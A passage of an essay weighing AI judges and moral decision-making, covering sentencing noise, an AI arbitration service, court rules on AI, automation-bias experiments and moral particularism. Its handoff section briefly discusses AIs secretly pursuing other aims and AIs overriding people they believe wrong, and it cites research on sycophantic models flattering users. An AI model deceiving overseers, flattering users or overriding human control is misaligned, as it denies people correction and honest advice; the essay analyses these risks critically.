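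A machine that always gives 8 years has no noise either, but its error is 9, which is worse than the judges'. Nobody can tell the good machine from the bad one without knowing that the right sentence is 5. Researchers can measure noise, unlike most faults, without knowing the right answer, by giving several judges the same file. The argument is therefore strong as a criticism of courts but weaker as a reason to trust machines, because researchers can't measure the remaining bias this way.

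Language models' judgements are also noisy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the rating scale alone can shift a model's ratings, so two courts using different prompts might also disagree. To remove this variation, all courts would have to use the same model with the same settings, but then they would all repeat its errors.

People also have to decide which variation is unwanted. In Posner and Saran's experiments, GPT-4o followed precedent where human judges were influenced by sympathy. Some people would consider that a reduction in noise, while others would see a loss of mercy.

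### Disputes that nobody hears

Both arguments so far compare a machine with a human judge, but many people with a legal claim never get to see a judge. Volokh says even a mediocre AI lawyer may be better than none for many people, and he thinks technology is the only realistic way to make expensive services much more accessible. He expects AI judges to help poor and middle-class litigants for the same reason.

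Suppose a customer owes a builder $8,000, and the builder has a 60% chance of proving it. Her claim is worth $4,800 on average. If pursuing it costs $6,000, she will drop it. If automation cuts the cost by 40%, to $3,600, she can expect to gain $1,200 by going ahead. She might reasonably accept a machine that was somewhat less accurate than a good human judge, because otherwise she would get no ruling.

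The customer may disagree, since cheaper claims also mean that more people have to defend themselves. Horton (2024) discusses this technology in arbitration, where the parties let a neutral outsider decide their dispute privately instead of going to court. He reports that AI prediction tools work well in simple cases about debts or whether a worker counts as an employee, which businesses routinely send to arbitration. He also points out that companies have a financial reason to want automation. Lawyers for consumers and workers have begun to file many individual claims at once, which can cost a company millions of dollars in fees. Automation could give each claimant a faster ruling, but it could also remove a cost that pushes companies to settle.

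The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, now offers an AI arbitrator. The service opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* explains that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, the arbitration equivalent of court judgments.

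The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. The claimant pays $2,500, and both sides submit their arguments and evidence. If the other side refuses to use the AI, a case that the parties had already agreed to arbitrate with the Association goes through ordinary arbitration.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties comment on the summaries.
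3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the Association's roster. A party can object, for instance on grounds of bias.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages and lawyers' fees.
5. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the award.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, only the human decides the case, but under the rules both parties consent to let the AI make a "preliminary decision". The two descriptions are compatible because the human can discard that decision. But the parties see neither the draft award nor the AI's analysis of the key issues, so they can't tell whether their arbitrator reconsidered the case or just signed the AI's draft.

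The American Arbitration Association reports early results for its AI arbitrator of 35–45% cost savings and 20–25% shorter resolution times. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, three weeks before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". As of March 2026 the service had not issued its first award, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The savings are therefore better read as estimates from tests than as results from decided cases.

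They also concern only time and money. The Association could learn something about quality by running Volokh's test on construction cases kept out of the training data. Experienced arbitrators would compare the AI's drafts with the original awards without knowing which was which. A supporter writing in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* admits not knowing whether AI can yet decide any kind of arbitration, and says the only way to find out is to try. Construction firms that choose the process, with a human signing the award, are a reasonable place to start. The Association itself answered "Not yet" when asked whether the system suited complex or subjective cases, so the example offers little support for letting machines decide whether someone acted cruelly.

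### Handing over the larger decisions

In *Why Should We Ever Automate Moral Decision Making?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives reasons to expect AI systems to take part in decisions with a moral component, though he concedes a good deal to the sceptics. Moral reasoning, unlike logic and strategic choice, has no widely accepted mathematical framework. He doubts that the environments in which developers train AI are rich enough for a system to learn ethics from scratch, and a system that learns from human decisions learns from imperfect examples. Software that matches kidney donors with patients shows why it is difficult to keep AI out of moral decisions. It can search more combinations than any committee could, but when two sets of transplants are medically equal, it needs some rule for choosing which patients receive a kidney.

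Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, which published it as a personal guest post. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people as well as more intelligent, and could keep up with a period of very rapid technological change. The author sets six conditions for the handoff:

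- **Alignment:** there is strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other aims.
- **Philosophical aptitude:** they want to find moral truths and will change their minds when they meet good evidence.
- **No lock-in:** they do not try to make their present values permanent.
- **Coherence:** their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence:** their ability matches the decisions people give them.
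- **Testing:** they have already made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

The author thinks present systems fail at least the coherence condition. But if Anthropic's model Claude were coherent enough to be president, the author would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be worse to build AIs that faithfully apply the values people hold today, though that plan might seem more cautious. One reason is that almost every past society practised serious oppression or cruelty that it considered acceptable, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid such errors. If the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on every later society, they would have made their mistakes permanent. We may be making comparable mistakes now, perhaps about the suffering of wild animals or about digital minds, if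 such minds can exist.

The other reason is that small differences in moral theory can matter enormously when a civilisation has the resources to act on them. Totalism is the view that a population is better the more total welfare it contains. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose an AI could create a billion lives with a welfare of 1 each. Under totalism, this is a gain of 1 billion. Under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5, it is a loss of 4 billion, because each life falls 4 short. An AI that permanently adopted the wrong theory could fill the universe with something worthless or bad.

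Our values will change unless we lock them in. The author expects that, without deliberate reflection, the values that survive will be those that spread most efficiently, whether or not they are good. If we don't lock our values in, the choice is whether careful thought by AIs or competition changes them.

This argument is more persuasive against permanent values than for AI control, because people can also revise their values without giving up power, as they did when they abolished slavery. The author replies that people rarely act on inconvenient moral arguments, and that a human veto over a wiser AI would be like an amateur's veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But Carlsen's results prove that he is the better player, and there is no comparable record for moral judgement. The author recognises this problem and leaves most of it for a later essay, but suggests that we could ask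 professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. This is the same approach as Volokh's panel, and it has a further difficulty. If an AI reached a true moral conclusion that most philosophers rejected, they might mark it down for the insight that would justify giving it power.

To protect against power grabs, governments might require leading models from several companies to agree before acting. This would help if one company had secretly trained its model to favour its own interests, but less so if the models had learned the same mistake from similar training data.

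### Uncertainty about what a good judge should do

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Cox (2026) identifies normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, as a problem for everyone who promises better decisions from machines. Hercules is the ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Normative uncertainty can remain after every factual question has an answer. A self-driving car's sensors might establish exactly whom it will hit if it turns and whom if it does not, and its owner might still not know which it should do.

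According to Cox, people who argue that we have a right only to a better decision, whether from a human or a machine, wrongly assume that we know what "better" means and that, when we don't, we can just pick an objective and build it into the machine. Cox objects that picking an objective like this ignores how much is at stake if we are wrong. It also violates dominance, the principle that we should not choose an option when another is at least as good on every view and better on some.

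A sentencing judge illustrates both objections. Suppose she is 70% confident that sentences should only deter crime, and 30% confident that it is gravely wrong to punish people more than they deserve. A fifth year in prison would deter slightly more, which is a gain of 1 on the first view, but it would be undeserved, which is a loss of 10 on the second. The expected value of adding the year is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so she stops at four years, whereas a machine built to pursue only the more probable view would add the fifth.

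Suppose that four-year and five-year sentences deter equally well. A machine that considers only deterrence could choose either. The judge chooses four years, because it is no worse for deterrence and better if desert matters. When she has to trade off one moral view against another, her calculation assumes that gains and losses on each share a common scale. Philosophers dispute that assumption, but she doesn't need it here.

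Cox's point also applies to the noise argument. A machine that sentenced everyone to five years would be perfectly consistent, and someone who cares only about variation would consider it an improvement. Volokh's design is less vulnerable to this objection because evaluators can weigh their own moral doubts when deciding whether an opinion persuades them, though somebody still has to choose the evaluators.

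Cox does not conclude that human judges are better than machines. One of the main arguments for human judges is that a decision-maker owes people an explanation that matches how it reached its decision. Cox argues that a judge who responds rationally to normative uncertainty often will not give one. The judge in the example might write an opinion about deterrence and never mention that a 30% doubt determined the sentence. If so, this requirement counts against good human judges as well as machines.

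The proposal by Bentham's Bulldog avoids the simplest form of Cox's objection, because nobody would build a single moral theory into the AIs and their values could change. If there are no objective moral truths, the AIs would act as a parliament of the theories people would accept after ideal reflection. In the proposal's example, totalists hold 50% of the seats, people who give no weight to creating extra happy lives 30%, and critical-level theorists 20%.

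The designers would still have to choose the parliament's procedure. Suppose the first two groups slightly favour a plan that the third considers catastrophic. Like the sentencing machine, a simple majority vote takes no account of the stakes, so the plan would pass by 80 to 20. If the groups can trade votes, the minority could block the plan by giving way on matters it cares about less. The same problem arises if the AIs believe they have found an objective moral truth. If they are 95% sure of a theory and act on it alone, they disregard a 5% chance of doing something terrible.

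The proposal therefore fixes a method for revising moral theories instead of fixing a theory, and we may be just as uncertain about the method. This is safer than fixing a theory, provided that using the method can reveal its faults. If it can't, the AIs could reflect for centuries and become more confident in the same error. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handoff should include a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which people could take back control. By then the AIs would be far more capable than the people using that process. It would have to work even if the AIs were sure that the people were wrong.

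## The middle position: machines advise and people decide

Courts tend to favour a compromise in which a machine may help with a judgement but a person must make it. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, defends it in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*. He argues that a judgment is an exercise of public power by someone who has taken an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable on appeal. A language model has taken no oath and "does not lose sleep over an innocent man in custody". A human judge could also be tried under the law she applies, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson demand.

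Supporters also hope to keep the machine's consistency, and this can work even with a fairly bad machine. In the earlier example, the judges give 3, 6 and 9 years when the right sentence is 5 (a mean squared error of 7), and the machine always gives 8 (an error of 9). If the machine only recommends 8 years and each judge moves halfway towards it, the sentences become 5.5, 7 and 8.5. The bias rises from 1 year to 2, but the noise squared falls from 6 to 1.5, so the error is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, which is lower than for the judges or the machine alone.

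This depends on how much weight the judges give the machine's recommendation. If every judge gives it a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, the error is (1 + 2*w*)² + 6(1 − *w*)². The error is smallest, at 5.4, when *w* is 0.4, and it exceeds 7, the judges' error without the machine, once *w* is above 0.8. Judges who ignore this machine therefore gain nothing, and those who nearly always adopt its recommendation would do better without it. The compromise needs people who consider the machine's advice and still judge for themselves, which is easier for the law to require than to bring about.

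### European law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans a few uses of AI outright and regulates others as "high-risk". One ban covers social scoring systems, which rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Nobody may supply or use such a system if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

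A city that cut a family's housing benefit because a program gave the parents' social media posts a low score would probably break this rule. A bank that scores borrowers on their finances normally would not, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that ordinary credit scoring typically counts as high-risk instead. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that officials have to assess each case individually.

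This ban is the closest the Act comes to barring automated moral judgement, but it depends on what happens to the person scored. A chatbot that calls a user's behaviour selfish, with no further consequence, falls outside it. A neighbouring ban reflects the middle position. It forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, but exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime.

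EU law classifies AI that assists judges as high-risk but does not forbid it. The high-risk category covers systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, which would include the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator if a supplier offered such a service in the EU. Suppliers must manage risks, document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output and must stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

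Systems that pose no significant risk can be exempt from the category, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task. A program that sorts exhibits by date might qualify. It is less clear whether a program that summarises the exhibits should, since the judge may never read what the summary omits.

The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date for every system on the Act's high-risk list, which includes court tools. The Omnibus also added two bans, which start on 2 December 2026, but they concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material.

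Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

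In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed what looked like a large loophole in the word "solely", which was that a company could pay somebody to click "approve". The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under that reasoning, the score's influence matters as well as who signs. The ruling does not affect a lender that really reconsiders each application, but somebody has to check whether it does.

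### Rules for courts

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, says courts in England and Wales will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material and remains fully accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled.

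The judiciary started its pilots with lower-risk work, such as transcribing, redacting, building chronologies and summarising. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, would dispute that summarising is lower-risk. In her report to the General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), she argues that it is extremely difficult to separate tools that only assist a judge from tools that interfere in the decision. A summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard that evidence.

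Satterthwaite's main legal claim is that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, which she derives from Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires access to a human judge. The Covenant does not mention machines, so a state bound by it could accept the right and reject her reading. She would extend the right to small claims, because a small sum may matter a great deal to the claimant. This conflicts with the argument that a cheap machine ruling is better than none. The conflict is milder if the claimant can choose the machine and keep the option of a human, since Satterthwaite objects to *requiring* people to give up human adjudication.

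She does not want AI kept out of courts. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and she accepts that many people there think a tool that speeds up decisions is worth the risk. She asks that judges choose the tools after consulting the public.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has issued AI guidelines for courts and individual judges. They contain 15 principles, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* dates their official launch to 4 December 2025. Courts may use AI for tasks such as translation, document search and help with drafting. They should not delegate judicial functions or let automated systems exert "decisive influence" over decisions, according to *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a summary by the law firm Marval. This standard is stricter than requiring a human signature, but it is also harder to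 apply because a judge may not know which factors determined her decision.

India's proposal is the most detailed. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) are a draft, which the court published for comment on 3 June 2026. Under the draft:

- No court may reach an outcome through an algorithm alone. AI output on guilt, liability or sentence is only advisory, and the judge must evaluate the question independently.
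- Nobody may use AI to score a person's risk of fleeing or reoffending, eligibility for bail or credibility as a witness. No authority may relax this.
- Courts may not use AI to predict how a dispute will end.
- With written approval, courts may use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation, legal research and summaries, among other things.
- An official who makes a palpably wrong decision cannot blame the software, even if it invented a fact or nobody can explain how it works.

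The second of these goes further than the compromise requires. A judge could receive a risk score and still decide about bail herself, yet the draft forbids the score. Satterthwaite's example of a biased tool helps explain why. COMPAS, which some American courts have used in sentencing, wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Someone who trusted judges to correct such errors would have less reason to ban the score.

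In other respects the draft is permissive. It creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI, so a court that refuses a tool must record its reasons. Judges must take reasonable care to verify what the software produces, but the responsible official may waive verification by giving written reasons, which a busy court could do routinely.

The draft also excludes unexplainable systems wherever they may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. It defines an explainable system as one that can give an understandable account of how it reached its output. A language model can always produce such an account, true or not, so the definition excludes little unless officials test the accounts.

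Most of these rules have little direct force against a court:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: social scoring | Suppliers and users of the system in the EU, public or private | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: court tools | Suppliers, and the courts that use the tools | Fines, once the duties apply; each member state decides how far public bodies pay them |
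| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever controls the use of the personal data | Complaints, lawsuits and fines, but data regulators may not supervise courts acting judicially |
| England and Wales | Judicial leaders and court administrators; separate guidance covers all judges and their staff | No penalty of its own; a litigant would have to appeal or complain in the usual way |
| India's draft | Nobody until a chief justice brings it into force | A committee of judges could suspend the system |
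| UNESCO's guidelines | Nobody; they are a model for national rules | Nothing directly |
| Satterthwaite's report | Nobody; states are bound by the treaty she interprets | Nothing directly |

ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports that India's rules were still a draft when Chief Justice Surya Kant described them to a conference on 1 October 2026. Speaking later, Chandrachud wanted changes before the court finalised them, including a way for litigants to challenge errors made by AI. But judges can already face consequences under existing law. He described a trial court in Andhra Pradesh that relied on four Supreme Court judgments that did not exist. The Supreme Court held that this was misconduct and not merely an error.

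None of these rules bars moral or aesthetic scoring in general. Anyone may train a model to label acts as wrong or to rate photographs for beauty. The legal limits depend on how the model is used. Under the AI Act, a system that grades students is high-risk, so a model that marked paintings for admission to an art school could be high-risk too, while the same model choosing pictures for a calendar would not be.

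### How far people defer

Satterthwaite doubts that keeping a human in the loop will be enough. A judge cannot easily inspect a system to see whether flawed data shaped its answer, and if she repeats all the work to check it, she loses the time the tool was supposed to save. Experiments partly support Satterthwaite's view, though many used tasks simpler than a trial.

In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge a series of defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Some saw its advice before judging and some afterwards. Wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. The participants were not judges and their verdicts had no real consequences, but the task is close to the one the court rules address.

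Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong advice from a machine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Each mammogram had a correct answer that these doctors could have found in the image. A judge who reads a plausible draft about whether a driver was careless has less to check it against. The two lawyers in the case have an incentive to point out mistakes, but they can do so only if they see the draft.

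Moral advice can have a similar effect. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT more than once whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers and asked them to judge one of two versions of the dilemma. In the first, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge.

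People's judgements moved towards the advice in both versions, and in the bridge case the advice changed which answer the majority gave. The advice influenced participants even when they knew that it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. So asking a judge whether she decided independently is not enough, because she may sincerely say yes and be wrong.

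The experiment tested an early version of ChatGPT on a standard puzzle in which participants had nothing at stake, and some of them may never have held a firm view. Later work makes the finding harder to dismiss as a quirk of one chatbot. *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that people followed bare advice about as readily as advice with arguments, and that this was also true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, a judge may rely on a clerk's advice in the same way.

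Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model, flattering answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated those answers as better. A judge has no personal quarrel to defend, but if she reveals her first impression in a prompt, the model may give her arguments for it, and she may mistake them for a second opinion.

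An experiment in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin, points the other way. Researchers randomly decided whether a judge would receive a risk score at a defendant's first hearing. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found no significant improvement in the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. The judge stayed independent, but the score did little to make decisions more consistent or accurate. Judges may also find a short numerical score easier to set aside than a finished draft in good legal prose, which newer systems can supply.

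People can therefore defer too much or too little, and the net effect varies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, presumably because those people could tell when to overrule it. This gives some support to the compromise in law and morals, if human judges are better than AI there. But the experiments mostly measured performance against known answers, which moral and aesthetic questions lack.

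### Keeping the judge independent

Defenders can reply that the experiments tested badly designed advice, and that courts could design it better. The simplest change is to have the judge record a provisional decision before seeing the machine's recommendation. In the study by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice did less damage when people saw it after making their own decision.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read images with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. In the sentencing example, answering first lowers *w*, which helps if judges were giving the advice too much weight and hurts if they were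 giving it too little.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) got a somewhat better result in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These obstacles reduced overreliance more than attaching an explanation to each suggestion. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit went mainly to those who already enjoyed thinking hard. If a court let judges choose their own software, they would probably choose a design that was more comfortable to use but less effective at reducing overreliance.

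**Requiring reasons** could help, depending on when judges have to give them. Satterthwaite repeats a warning from an earlier UNESCO toolkit that judges may start justifying why they did not follow the machine instead of explaining their decisions. A rule that requires reasons only for departures makes it easier to agree with the machine, which may influence ambitious judges. Satterthwaite reports that AI tools in China already monitor judges' decisions and reward conformity with the model's output. It would be safer to require reasons in every case and to have the judge write at least an outline before seeing the machine's draft, because otherwise the machine could supply the reasons too.

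**Random audits** would give the judge a reason to check, even in cases that no litigant can afford to appeal. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that accountability has some of the effect that defenders expect, provided that people believe somebody will review their decisions.

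An auditor could insert drafts with known errors and withdraw them before they took effect. Some of the errors should be hard to spot. Chandrachud observes that anyone can catch a citation to a non-existent case in 30 seconds, but that a real judgment with an invented paragraph "will pass every casual check". However, planted errors only work for questions with a ground truth.

Another kind of audit needs no ground truth. Suppose a court randomly withholds the machine's draft in a fifth of cases, has the judge decide those alone, and then compares her decisions with the drafts. If she differs from the machine in 25% of the cases she decides alone, but overrules it in only 2% of those where she sees the draft first, the gap shows how much the draft is changing her decisions, though not who was right. This audit would also take less time than having her decide every case before seeing the draft.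 If she needs 60 minutes to decide a case alone and 10 to approve a draft, the average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 minutes per case, not counting the comparison.

Rules could demand evidence of this kind before a court adopts a tool. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimize faulty systems and leave frontline officials to take the blame for errors. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use a system. India's draft requires an assessment of each tool's risks and of how a human will stay involved, and it allows trials in a controlled environment, but does not require courts to measure how often judges catch the tool's mistakes.

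Courts can run such tests. Satterthwaite describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that compares judges with and without an AI tool called JudgeGPT. A trial like that can measure the speed and quality of rulings. If it also varied whether judges saw the machine's answer before or after forming their own, it could measure how much they defer to it, and so test the rules' assumption that judges decide independently.

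## Can moral and aesthetic judgement be written down or learned?

If somebody could write down everything that a good judge of morals or art knows, a programmer could turn it into software and critics could inspect it line by line. Many people who want to bar machines from judging hold the uncodifiability thesis, that no finite set of rules would be enough. The thesis is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) suggests Aristotle as a forefather, because he held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part". The thesis is a serious obstacle to programs built from written rules, but a much smaller one to systems that learn from examples.

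### Why a moral rulebook might always fail

The best-known modern defence is *Virtue and Reason* (1979), by the philosopher John McDowell. He starts with kindness, which he argues takes more than sparing people's feelings. A kind person can also tell when somebody's rights matter more than somebody else's feelings. Suppose a manager lets an anxious employee take the credit for a colleague's work because the truth would upset him. She has spared his feelings, but on McDowell's account this is not real kindness. A rule for kindness would therefore have to cover fairness too, and every other virtue that might bear on a case.

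His argument against a rulebook runs roughly as follows:

1. A good moral judge reliably gets new cases right.
2. If her knowledge consisted of rules, each verdict would follow from a general rule and the facts, as a conclusion follows from premises.
3. However carefully she wrote her rules out, a case would eventually turn up in which applying them mechanically gave a verdict she thought wrong, even though she had not changed her mind.
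4. So her knowledge does not consist of rules that she could write out.

The argument depends most on step 3, which McDowell supports mainly by appealing to experience. For example, the rule "Return what you borrow" fails if the owner of a borrowed axe wants it back to attack his neighbour. We can add an exception for dangerous owners, but then we need another for a dangerous owner who needs the axe to escape a burning house. A long record of failed exceptions is good evidence that the next one will fail too, but it does not prove that no rulebook could ever work.

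A utilitarian would reject step 3 for a different reason. "Do whatever produces the most happiness" is one short rule that covers every case, and if its answer seems wrong to us, we may be the ones who are mistaken. McDowell has to assume that a good judge's view of the case is better evidence than the rule.

But even a utilitarian could not expect a programmer to build a working judge from that one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that help people decide what to do. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" gives an investor more practical help. A moral theory might likewise be true but useless to a programmer.

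McDowell expects a deeper objection. If a judge's verdicts follow no rule, she may seem to be making up each answer as she goes rather than judging consistently. He replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4".

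We are right to be confident that pupils won't do this. McDowell thinks our confidence rests on a shared human sense of which things are similar, not on a rule that operates mechanically inside the pupil. If even arithmetic depends on that shared sense, moral judgement can depend on it and still be consistent.

This reply removes one reason for thinking that a moral rulebook must exist, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. "Add 2" is still a rule, and computers follow it without sharing anyone's sense of similarity.

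McDowell also concedes that scientists might discover a physical mechanism in the pupil and predict from it that he will write 1002. His thesis concerns principles that a person could state and reason from, so it leaves open whether a program containing billions of numbers could produce the same verdicts as a good judge.

He then imagines someone who writes 1002 and 1004 correctly but feels as if habit has taken over from reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who thinks a machine with a perfect record still wouldn't be deciding for reasons, could use this example. The example should not trouble anyone who cares only whether the numbers are right.

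### Reasons that change sides

Particularists deny that morality is best understood through principles. Jonathan Dancy, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially radical, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. For example, if a remark is funny, that is usually a reason to make it at a party. At a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet, and when someone is giving directions to an ambulance driver, it may be no reason either way.

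W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher, held the more moderate view that some features, such as being an act of gratitude, always count in an act's favour, though something more important may outweigh them. Dancy denies that features are even this consistent.

Dancy's claim that circumstances can reverse a reason doesn't by itself show that nobody can write the rules down. "If a remark is funny, make it at a party but not at a funeral" is a short rule in which the same feature counts for making the remark in one setting and against it in another. The claim supports that conclusion only if there is no limit to the circumstances that can reverse a reason.

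It does rule out one simple kind of machine, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Suppose a program should approve of a funny remark at a party and a plain remark at a funeral, and disapprove of a plain remark at a party and a funny remark at a funeral. Let *f* be the weight for being funny, *s* the weight for a solemn occasion and *c* a constant, and let a positive total mean approval. The program then needs:

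- *f* + *c* > 0 (funny, at a party)
- *s* + *c* > 0 (plain, at a funeral)
- *c* < 0 (plain, at a party)
- *f* + *s* + *c* < 0 (funny, at a funeral)

Adding the top two lines gives *f* + *s* + 2*c* > 0, and adding the bottom two gives *f* + *s* + 2*c* < 0. These cannot both be true, so no choice of weights works.

The program can get all four cases right if it has one more weight, for remarks that are both funny and made on a solemn occasion. With *f* = 1, *s* = 1, *c* = −0.5 and −2 for the combination, the totals are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. But twenty yes-or-no features can occur in 1,048,576 combinations, far more than anyone could weigh by hand. Neural networks learn from examples which combinations matter. This proof does not apply to the LAION picture scorer, because although its last step is a weighted sum, the numbers it weighs come from an image network that has already combined many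 features of the picture.

More cautious particularists accept that there may be some moral principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that perhaps the strongest defensible version of particularism is that good moral thinking does not depend on principles, which are at best "crutches" that a sensitive person would not need. This version is a poor argument against machine learning, because a system that learns from cases doesn't need anyone to supply principles either.

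### Taste without rules

Discussions of beauty have a similar history, but it is less clear that there is anything to get right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, Immanuel Kant set two basic conditions for a judgement of taste. It must be subjective, resting on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, and universal, claiming to hold for everyone. Someone who says she likes sweet wine speaks only for herself, but if she calls a palace beautiful, she implies that other people ought to agree, although no rule would let her prove it to them.

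On Kant's account, a machine that feels no pleasure cannot make a judgement of taste, however well it predicts other people's. Even a correct prediction that 95% of viewers will like a picture would not settle whether it is beautiful, because Kant's second condition concerns whether they ought to agree.

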